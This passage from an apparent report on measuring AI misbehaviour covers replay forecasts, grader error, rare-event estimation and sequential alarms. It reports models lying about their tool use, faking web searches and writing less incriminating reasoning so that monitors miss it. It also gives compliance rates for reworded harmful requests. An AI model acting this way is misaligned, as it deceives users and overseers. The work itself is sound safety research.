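| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
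| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7. Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs (20 for each of three models).

A correlation this high is easy to achieve because some misbehaviours are over 100 times as common as others, and their order changes little from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 between forecast and outcome. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87, and the median error is also about 1.5.

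Before seeing the results, Williams and colleagues publicly registered the hypothesis that the replay would beat this simple forecast. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. The replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the results did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). The average depends heavily on a few common misbehaviours. Leaving out fabricated facts would have put the replay ahead, while leaving out lying about tools would have put it much further behind.

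The replay did better where rates changed most, and was more accurate than the simple forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, the simple forecast is necessarily wrong by at least that factor in all 11. Nobody knows before release which categories will change this much, so a manager deciding whether to release a model can see only which forecasts differ from the old rates. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's observed rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and five of those eight got the direction of the change right.

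A better comparison is between two replays, one with each model, because any bias that affects both equally cancels out. Williams and colleagues used this method for the 12 out of 13 result.

The final GPT-5.4 forecasts also date from after the model's release. The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release, then improved the replay and filed new ones on 20 April, a day before it looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts beat rates estimated from Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006), but the team then found a mistake that had made those estimates look worse than they were. Correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. For the original March forecasts, the p-value was 0.13.

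### Where the errors came from

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so OpenAI had forecast a drop to about a sixth of that rate, but it roughly tripled.

Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error. They first replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates beyond chance had to come from the replay itself. They then compared the results with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations, and this comparison showed the effect of changes in what users asked.

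Most of the largest errors came from the replay. If it had reproduced the live service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software it used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT. A small total error doesn't prove that the replay is realistic, because errors from the replay and from using older conversations can cancel. For example, if the replay halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will look perfect.

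Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and networks that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the response to each tool call. They gave this simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to networks. They then asked a judge model to pick the real transcript from pairs of real and simulated ones. The judge picked the simulated transcript 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. The second figure is close to chance, although it shows only that one model couldn't tell the transcripts apart.

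Changes in what users ask affected the forecasts less than one might expect. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. With WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time. A researcher without access to OpenAI's logs could therefore make a rough forecast, at least for chat.

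### Variation while the model stays the same

Rates also varied from week to week while a single model was in use. In the median category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, but in the categories that varied most, the changes between models were larger. OpenAI updated its system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, while the models were in use, so the weekly variation may reflect changes in the models' behaviour as well as in what people asked.

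Shifts in usage make thresholds harder to set. Suppose a misbehaviour normally occurs in 10 of every 100,000 turns, and a company grades 200,000 turns a month. It expects 20 cases and investigates if it finds 29 or more, which would happen by chance in about 3% of months. If exam season brings in more students and the rate rises to 14 per 100,000, the count has a 45% chance of reaching 29, even though nobody has changed the model.

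Whether that is a false alarm depends on the purpose of the indicator. If the purpose is to track harm to users, the alarm is correct, because they did receive more bad replies. If it is to tell whether a new version is worse, the company needs both versions to answer the same conversations. The company could also base the threshold on how much the rate varied in past months, much as the NRC used past data to set its white threshold for shutdowns. That would reduce false alarms but make it easier to miss a modest decline in the model's behaviour.

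### Searching for new kinds of misbehaviour

Williams and colleagues also preregistered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in about 0.003% or more of ChatGPT turns. Their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind, which is consistent with the prediction.

The figure of 0.003% comes from the size of the sample. The team assumed that the audit would catch any behaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 turns, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. To keep the chance of missing any of them to 5%, it allowed a 0.5% chance for each. The limit is the rate θ at which

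P(fewer than 10 cases in 700,000 turns) = 0.5%

This is true when the expected number of cases is 20, so θ = 20 / 700,000, or 0.00286%. The rule of three would give a limit about seven times lower, but only if the audit could recognise a new misbehaviour from a single case.

The limit depends most on the assumption that ten cases are always enough. If the audit needed 50, the limit would rise to 0.01%. The evidence for the assumption is thin because it comes from one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking. This behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team showed afterwards that an audit of replayed conversations would have found it before release.

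OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from a test of a different monitor, which rates the misbehaviour of OpenAI's internal coding agents from 0 to 4. To imitate a new kind of misbehaviour, researchers removed a known category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave at least a 2 to 95% of the cases previously rated 3, but it gave a 3 to fewer than half of them. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they would probably have missed many of these cases.

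In a service that sends a billion replies a month, a behaviour just under the 0.003% limit would still occur more than 28,000 times a month. OpenAI says the replay can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, so estimating its rate requires methods that don't depend on observing it in the sample.

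### False alarms from graders

All of these figures count what the graders flag, which can differ from what the model did. The forecast and the outcome both depend on the same graders, so a close match between them doesn't show that the graders are accurate. If most flags were false alarms, the two would match closely almost regardless of how the new model behaved.

False alarms matter most when the misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 100,000 turns. The grader catches 90% of these cases, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 clean turns. The number of flags per 100,000 turns is then

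0.9 × 1 + 10 = 10.9

Of the 10.9 flags per 100,000 turns, 10 are false alarms. If the model misbehaves twice as often, the flagged rate rises only to 0.9 × 2 + 10 = 11.8. With a perfect grader, the company could detect this doubling with about 80% power after a million turns. With the actual grader, it would need about 8.5 million turns, even if it knew the old flagged rate exactly. A rise in false alarms from 10 to 10.9 per 100,000 would produce the same increase in flags with no change in the model's behaviour.

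OpenAI's replay suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other. GPT-5.5 also scored worse than its predecessor on the Challenging Prompts for hate. OpenAI traced the worse score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

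Analysts can try to correct for a grader's errors. Writing the misbehaviour's prevalence as θ, the flagged rate is

flagged rate = sensitivity × θ + false-positive rate × (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model graders. In the example, the correction converts 10.9 flags per 100,000 into the true rate of 1 per 100,000.

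The formula subtracts the false-positive rate from a flagged rate that is nearly the same, so a slight error in the false-positive rate can be larger than the result. Suppose people check the grader on 100,000 clean turns. They should expect 10 false alarms but could easily find 7 or 13. With 7, the corrected rate is 4.3 per 100,000. With 13, it is −2.3, which is impossible. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes this defect in medical screening, where the estimate turns negative whenever the flagged rate is below the false-positive rate. To estimate the false-positive rate to within about 1 per 100,000, people would have to check around four million clean turns, and that margin would still be as large as the rate they wanted to measure.

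*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. Here the denominator is 0.9, close to the ideal of 1, so a grader can avoid this instability and still be useless for such a rare misbehaviour. Using one set of error rates for several models also assumes that the grader errs at the same rates on all of them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that the grader should be checked on a sample drawn the same way as the main one, because a more convenient sample may be easier or harder to grade.

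It usually takes less work to have people read the flagged replies. In 700,000 turns, this grader would flag about 76, of which about six would be genuine. A reviewer could probably read them all in a day or two. The number of confirmed cases would then double if the rate of misbehaviour doubled. Reviewers can't find cases that the grader missed, but at 90% sensitivity those are only about one in a million turns.

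Even a flagged rate of zero can mislead if sensitivity is low. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on automated judges of agents that handle transactions, reports a sensitivity of only about 20% for one judge and describes a case in which the flagged rate was zero. It concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge does not indicate how common the defects are.

At least some of OpenAI's graders must raise far fewer false alarms than the one in the example. The extremism grader flagged only 0.1 in every 100,000 GPT-5 turns, so its false-positive rate on those turns can't have been much higher than that.

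### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has changed its measurements since the study. In April 2026 it forecast that graders would flag 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 turns for harassment. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put the forecast at 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. But replays of the two models showed no significant difference in harassment, so most of the drop presumably came from changes in the replay or the grading. If a threshold of 30 had been set in April, the first forecast would have exceeded it and the second would have been well below it, without any real improvement.

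OpenAI said these changes kept it from fairly comparing its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened after release, so the last of the five steps failed for the next model after the study. The NRC avoided a similar problem by starting its precursor trend in 2001, when it widened what it counted. OpenAI could also run the old and new versions of its method on the same conversations for a while to convert old thresholds to the new scale.

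OpenAI compared the two replays and found two statistically significant changes for GPT-5.6 Sol: a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of roughly 40% in harmful mental health replies. It used a 10% significance level and did not correct for testing several categories. With ten categories, tests at that level would produce one false positive on average even if nothing had changed. The replay seems to have become more accurate, since its median error when reproducing GPT-5.5's real rates was a factor of 1.2.

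For its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to write incriminating things in its reasoning, which monitors read. If that made the monitor half as sensitive, the number of correct flags would halve even if Astra behaved no better. There is some reason to doubt that the effect is so large. OpenAI found the evasion mostly in tests that told the model to avoid detection. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from their graders in the WildChat replays, the average error for dishonest and evasive behaviour rose only from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, and the difference was not statistically significant.

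## Estimating model behaviours too rare to appear in a sample

A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100 million per query should occur about ten times in a billion queries. A test of 100,000 queries has only a 0.1% chance of catching it, and a developer would need about 300 million test queries for a 95% chance. OpenAI's replay of ChatGPT conversations can miss rare behaviours for the same reason. A Bayesian update, like the one in the reactor equipment index, would give an estimate above zero even if the test found no cases, but that estimate would depend almost entirely on the prior.

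Researchers have tried two main ways to estimate how often a model shows behaviours too rare to appear in a sample. One is to measure how close each query comes to triggering the behaviour, and extrapolate. The other is to make the behaviour more common, then correct the estimate for that increase.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse the same request 999 times and comply once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces a bad reply the query's elicitation probability. This probability shows how close each pass was to a failure, which a test with one reply per query cannot show because it yields only a pass or a fail.

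Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. To forecast how high these get as the number of queries grows, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score that rises with p:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They assume that, among the highest scores, the share of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

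ln(share) = aψ + b, where a is negative

The highest score in n queries should be close to the score that 1 query in n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test gives a and b. Under this relation, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose the fitted line puts the highest probability at 1 in a million for 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 for 1,000 queries. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is a drop of a third, and the line continues like this:

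| Queries | −ln p | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (size of the test) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 15 |

The developer would probably see no bad replies in the test. But adding up the fitted probabilities for 100,000 queries gives about a 10% chance of at least one bad reply.

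The forecast depends heavily on a few queries. If the value for 1,000 queries were 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1 in 60 to 1 in 160. The forecast also depends on the shape of the line. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics behind the method, shows that the highest values from many distributions tend towards one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution. If another shape fits better, the error is likely to grow as the forecast extends to more queries.

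### How well the extrapolation worked

The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on the company's Claude 3 and 3.5 models. For misuse, they had a model write 100,000 queries seeking dangerous chemical or biological information on each of 19 topics. They made forecasts from small sets of these queries and compared them with the results from separate sets of up to 90,000. They also tested whether a model would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions, using 100,000 sets of standing instructions.

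The comparison method fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. These are the average errors of both methods, in factors of ten, so that 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low:

| Forecast | Line through top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
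| Misuse: chance of at least one bad reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: share of instructions that trigger one | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Forecasting too high is the better error, because a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

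For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular answer, which takes a single pass through the model. A model can reveal the same information in many different wordings, so they also ran a smaller test in which they sampled 100 or 500 replies to each query and checked them for a telling keyword. The forecasts of the highest probability were wrong by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 when assuming that the highest value in the test would stay the highest. When the highest probability rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in the larger set, the method predicted this three times out of four.

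The larger sets were at most about 1,000 times the size of the tests. Jones and colleagues think that reaching billions of queries would require only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a million-fold increase. In the example, extending the line that far gives a 45% chance of a bad reply to the worst query in a billion, and a small bend in the line could change that figure a lot.

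Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. In deployment, queries change as attackers switch approaches after one fails and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability after release, which would partly account for these changes. This probability could serve as a leading indicator, since it might rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 before anyone received a bad reply.

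### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

Measuring a small elicitation probability takes a lot of samples. If a prompt gets a harmful reply 1 time in 10,000, a developer who samples 500 replies has a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples with importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They sample from a substitute model that misbehaves more often, then give each harmful reply a weight to correct for this. The estimate is

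estimated risk = (1/k) × sum of [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

Here k is the number of sampled replies, p(x) is the probability that the real model would give reply x, and q(x) is the probability that the substitute would. The value of h(x) is 1 if an automated judge labels reply x harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the substitute gives a harmful reply 1 time in 5, and each harmful reply is 2,000 times as likely from the substitute as from the real model. In 500 samples there should be about 100 harmful replies, each with a weight of 1/2,000. These weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by the 500 samples gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000, which is the real model's rate.

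In this ideal case, 500 weighted samples would give as precise an estimate as more than a million direct samples. In practice, the ratio varies between replies, and a few large weights can dominate the average. Angell and colleagues report that about 500 weighted samples could match the estimates from 10,000 direct samples.

Angell and colleagues made the substitute models by altering the real model's internal activations as it ran, which made it less likely to refuse. The change must be large enough to produce enough harmful replies, but if it is too large, many of them will be replies the real model would almost never give. Those replies get tiny weights in the estimate, which makes it unreliable. They chose the size of the change automatically, using a tenth of the prompts. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so developers can use it on their own models, but outsiders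 can't use it on most commercial ones.

The comparison with direct sampling is weakest for the rarest behaviours. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000, a direct sample of 10,000 replies should contain only one harmful reply. That result is compatible with a true risk of anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 per 10,000, so an estimate that agrees with it gains little support. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, far too low for direct sampling to confirm.

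Importance sampling also estimates how often the judge would flag the real model's replies, including false alarms. People would therefore need to read the flagged replies, as with OpenAI's graders.

#### When the substitute misses a type of failure

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if the substitute could produce every harmful reply that the real model could. Suppose the real model gives detailed harmful instructions 6 times in 100,000 and encourages a distressed user to do something dangerous 4 times in 100,000, for a total risk of 10 in 100,000. If the substitute never encourages distressed users to do dangerous things, the estimate will settle at 6 in 100,000 instead of 10, however many samples are taken.

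Language models normally give every possible word at least a tiny probability, so the substitute is more likely to produce a failure very rarely than never. Suppose it encourages the distressed user 1 time in 100,000 and the real model does so four times as often, which gives each such reply a weight of 4. There is a 99.5% chance that none will appear in 500 samples, and the estimate will then be about 6 in 100,000 instead of the true 10. If one does appear, it adds 4/500, or 800 in 100,000, which is 80 times the true total. The estimates would average out to the true total over many repeated sets of samples, but nearly every individual estimate would be wrong.

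Angell and colleagues mix some of the real model's word probabilities into the substitute's, so the substitute can produce anything the real model can. This removes the error that persists even with unlimited samples, but it doesn't make a missed failure common enough to appear in 500 samples. A developer could also build several substitutes in different ways and compare the results. Disagreement would be a warning, but all the substitutes might miss the same failure.

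### Reaching rare behaviour in stages

Two other studies from 2026 start with ordinary output and move towards the extreme in steps. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (February 2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues studied TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on simple children's stories. They gave it the start of a story and estimated how often it would continue with text that was very hard to read, as measured by a standard formula based on word and sentence length.

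Their method repeatedly edits one continuation. It cuts the text at a random point, has the model generate a new ending, and accepts or rejects the change based on the readability score. By gradually increasing the preference for hard-to-read text, the researchers collected many extreme examples, which they then reweighted to recover the original probabilities, as in importance sampling. A separate study of the extreme examples found continuations that repeated one syllable dozens of times, to some of which the model assigned quite high probabilities.

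Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, published in September, vary the prompt instead. They convert random numbers into strings of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the help of a second model. They then estimate how often such a prompt causes an extremely long or repetitive reply, which wastes computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its high reasoning setting, the limit was 20,000 tokens, and the calculation had four stages:

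1. The researchers sent the model 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the replies had at least 878 tokens.
2. They made small changes to the prompts behind those replies, keeping only changes that still produced at least 878 tokens. The longest tenth of the new set had at least 1,719.
3. They did the same again from 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth had at least 8,118.
4. They repeated the process from 8,118 tokens. This time 33.5% of the set reached 20,000.

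The estimated probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000. A reactor risk assessment also multiplies probabilities, but here each factor is measured among prompts that passed the previous stage, so the stages need not be independent.

The calculation used 3,700 prompts. The same number of random prompts would have produced only about 1.2 replies of that length. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the staged method gave an estimate of 1.3% from 1,900 prompts. Random sampling with the same number of prompts would have found about 25 long replies, which is enough for a reasonable estimate. In 16 of the 40 evaluations of open-weight models, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts triggered the behaviour, so the researchers didn't need the stages.

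The studies measure different things and checked their results differently:

| Study | What it estimates | Models | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Highest and total risk across many more queries | Claude 3 and 3.5 models | Separate sets of up to 90,000 queries |
| Dorman and colleagues | Chance of an extreme continuation of a fixed prompt | TinyStories-8M | About 4 million direct samples |
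| Angell and colleagues | Chance of a bad reply to a fixed prompt | Small open-weight models | 10,000 direct samples per prompt |
| Eshra and colleagues | Chance that an artificial prompt triggers a runaway reply | Ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Direct sampling in four configurations |

The February study's check is more thorough, but it used a model far smaller than any in commercial use. Dorman and colleagues used about as much computation for the direct samples as for their own method, calculated confidence intervals, and discarded runs that had not stabilised. For behaviours too rare to appear in the direct samples, they doubled the length of the runs to see how much the estimates changed. Some estimates for the rarest behaviours changed by nearly 100%, so those are probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

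The September study covers much more capable models. Eshra and colleagues ran their method five times in each of the four configurations, and the averages agreed with direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those comparisons.

Both methods work best when a score worsens gradually, as length and readability do. A customer's records are either destroyed or not, so until a search finds a case, nothing shows whether it is getting closer. Dorman and colleagues say such cases need a smoother substitute score. For the cloud company's agent, the score might count the steps towards the loss that have occurred.

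### The risk of one prompt and the frequency in real use

None of these figures is the rate at which users would encounter the behaviour. That rate also depends on what people ask:

frequency in use = sum over all prompts of (share of queries × chance of a bad reply)

Suppose 1 query in 10 million is a harmful request, and the model complies with 1 in 1,000 of these. Every other query has a 1 in a billion chance of producing the same kind of reply. In a billion queries, the harmful requests would produce 0.1 bad replies on average, and the ordinary queries about 1. A developer who tested only harmful requests would miss the source of most bad replies, even though each harmful request is a million times as likely as an ordinary query to produce one.

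A small chance of a harmful reply matters more when someone can send the same prompt repeatedly. A person who sends a request 10,000 times, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success each time, has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. Angell and colleagues tested repeated sampling on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, always chose the most likely next word, it complied with 1.6% of them. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had complied at least once with 74%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, so a test with one reply per request would have missed this difference.

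Even a precise estimate for one prompt may not apply to another that means the same thing. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, the estimated risk for Qwen2.5-7B was 2 in 10,000 in the original wording and 45% in the riskiest rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the difference somewhat, because some estimates are too high by chance, but direct sampling confirmed a large effect. With 100 replies per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B complied at least once with 11% of a sample of original requests and 61% of their riskiest rewordings.

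A developer therefore needs estimates for many prompts. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to accurately predict the highest risks among the other 70%. This test was fairly easy because the second group was only about twice the size of the first. Also, if they split the rewordings at random, as their description suggests, most original requests had rewordings in both groups.

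The artificial prompts in the September study are even further from real use. Changing the second model that helped generate them shifted some estimates by up to a factor of 100, even though the model under test stayed the same. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are for comparing models under the same conditions and do not estimate how common the behaviour is after release.

A developer could combine these methods by taking prompts from recent conversations, as OpenAI did for its replay, estimating the risk of each by importance sampling, and extrapolating from the riskiest to the full volume of use. Angell and colleagues suggest feeding their estimates into the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, which would then use the probability of any harmful reply instead of the probability of one particular answer. The combined method would still not cover prompts that nobody has sent yet.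 Changes in usage had only a modest effect on OpenAI's forecasts of more common behaviours, but if only 1 prompt in 10 million triggers a behaviour, a single new trick that spreads online could cause most of the cases.

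## Raising alarms from live monitoring data

An operator can discover a new trick only by watching live use, and the sooner it notices, the fewer bad replies reach users. So it has reason to check its indicators daily or even hourly. But an ordinary significance test is designed for a single check. If the operator repeats the test as data come in, each check adds to the risk of a false alarm.

Suppose the true rate in the cloud company's test for lost records stays at one loss a year. A single check after ten years has a 4.9% chance of a false alarm. If the company checks every year, using the correct 5% limit for the data collected so far, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is about 11%, and it would be higher if losses did not come in whole numbers. Klim McPherson showed in 1974 that ten checks can raise a 5% false-alarm rate to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's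 *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Daily checks for a year would raise it to about 45%, and if the checks never stopped, a false alarm would be certain eventually.

One remedy is to use a stricter threshold at each check. In McPherson's example, a threshold of 1.07% at each of the ten checks brings the overall rate back to 5%. Clinical trials can do this because researchers fix the number and timing of the checks in advance. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) points out that fixing them in advance is rarely feasible in online experiments. It is no easier for an operator who will monitor a service indefinitely.

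### Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm

Sequential methods limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitoring, however often anyone looks. For the lost records, the company could keep a running score:

score = 2^(losses so far) × e^(−losses expected so far)

The score is the probability of the record if the danger had doubled, divided by its probability if nothing had changed. Each loss doubles the score, and each year without a loss divides it by about 2.7. If nothing has changed, the score averages 1 at any fixed time, and Ville's inequality implies that its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check every minute and raise an alarm at 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

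The drawback is that the limit is higher at any given time. The alarm requires six losses instead of four after one year, and 19 instead of 16 after ten years. But the company no longer has to wait for a set date. If the danger has doubled from the start, the alarm comes after a little over eight years on average, whereas the earlier test needed ten years of data to exceed 80% power.

The same idea can produce a range of plausible values for a rate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one chosen time. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that they all contain the true value. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones, but *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) shows how to make them shrink nearly as fast as ordinary intervals do as data accumulate.

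A long safe history makes the running score slow to react. After ten typical years at the old rate, the score would have fallen to about 0.05, and detecting a doubling of the incident rate from then on would take roughly 16 years. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this by tracking the logarithm of the score and never letting it fall below zero, so safe years can't keep lowering it. The company gives up the lifetime guarantee, because a CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, but the chart's designer chooses how long that takes on average.

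### Charting the tasks between events

Hospitals and factories often monitor rare events by recording how much exposure passes between events. *How to display results for rare events* (Walberg and Brustad, 2019) describes a group of four Norwegian hospitals that charts the number of operations between serious infections. According to *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures*, such a chart may reveal a change sooner than monthly percentages because it has a point for every event and does not restart each month.

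Suppose the cloud company's permission check blocks an attempt to delete a live database once per million tasks on average. If the attempts are independent and the rate is constant, the chance that the next one arrives within x tasks is

1 − e^(−x / 1,000,000)

For 50,000 tasks, this is 4.9%. The company's agent gets through that many in a little under four hours. If it raised an alarm whenever two attempts came closer together than that, about one event in 20 would trigger a false alarm. A lower limit gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change:

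| Alarm if the gap is under | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubled rate | Average time to detect a tenfold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 tasks | 2 months | 16 days | 18 hours |
| 10,000 tasks | 10 months | 2.5 months | 3 days |
| 2,000 tasks | 4 years | 12.5 months | 15 days |

The last row is a poor trade-off. The company gets few false alarms but needs about a year to notice that attempts have doubled, because it judges each gap separately. *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* (Fang, Khoo and Lee, 2013) compared several ways of combining gaps, all with one false alarm per 500 events on average. A chart that treats each gap separately needed about 250 events to detect a doubled rate. Adding up the gaps in groups of four reduced this to 56, and a moving average that gives recent gaps more weight reduced it to about 19. Nineteen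 events at the doubled rate would take about four weeks at the cloud company, but more than nine years for losses that normally happen once a year.

How the limit is set also matters. Many charts put it three standard deviations from the average. Gaps between random events have a standard deviation about as large as their average, so the lower limit would be below zero and no gap could cross it. In *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017) set each chart to give one false alarm per 10,000 patients, but the chart of patients between events still could not detect increases because its lower limit was at or close to zero. When the rate of an event rose from 1% to 3% of patients, a CUSUM detected the rise after 320 patients on average, compared with 600 for a chart of the percentage in each batch.

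The formula and the table assume that events are independent. Copies of one agent tend to fail on the same inputs, so blocked deletions will probably come in clusters. Short gaps would then be more common than the formula predicts, even if the average rate is steady. The company could count each cluster as one event, or base the limit on its own past gaps.

### Combining automated labels with a few trusted ones

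Blocked deletions appear in a log, but somebody has to judge whether an answer is wrong or harmful. People are slow and expensive, and graders make mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use both. An automated labeller judges a large sample, people judge a small one, and the labeller also judges the small sample so that its bias can be measured:

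estimated error rate = automated rate on the large sample + (trusted rate − automated rate on the small sample)

Suppose an automated labeller marks 12% of 1,500 answers as wrong. On another 100 answers, it marks 14% as wrong and people mark 9%. The estimated error rate is 12% + (9% − 14%), or 7%. A bad labeller doesn't bias this estimate but does make it noisier, so the method relies less on automated labels when they have agreed poorly with people's labels.

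Zhang and colleagues turn these estimates into a confidence sequence and raise an alarm when its lower bound exceeds the error rate from a trusted earlier period by more than a tolerance. The method extends *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), which used only trusted labels.

They call the false-alarm guarantee "assumption-free", and it requires no assumptions about how the data change over time or how good the labeller is. But the method needs a loss between 0 and 1 for each answer and at least one trusted label at every step, and the trusted labels must come from a random sample of current use. If the company had people check only the answers that users complained about, the guarantee would no longer hold.

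Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one trusted and 15 automated labels per step. In the first test, they gradually added noise to the pictures given to an image classifier. Its average error passed the permitted level at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760, compared with 800 using trusted labels alone. An earlier method with no trusted labels raised no alarm. The second test used a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answering questions from five collections, including medical exams and common-sense puzzles. Harder questions began at step 200, the average error passed the permitted level at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using trusted labels alone. The alarm came at about step 450 when GPT-4.1 supplied the automated labels. The false-alarm rate in the question-answering test stayed below its 15% target when there was no harmful change.

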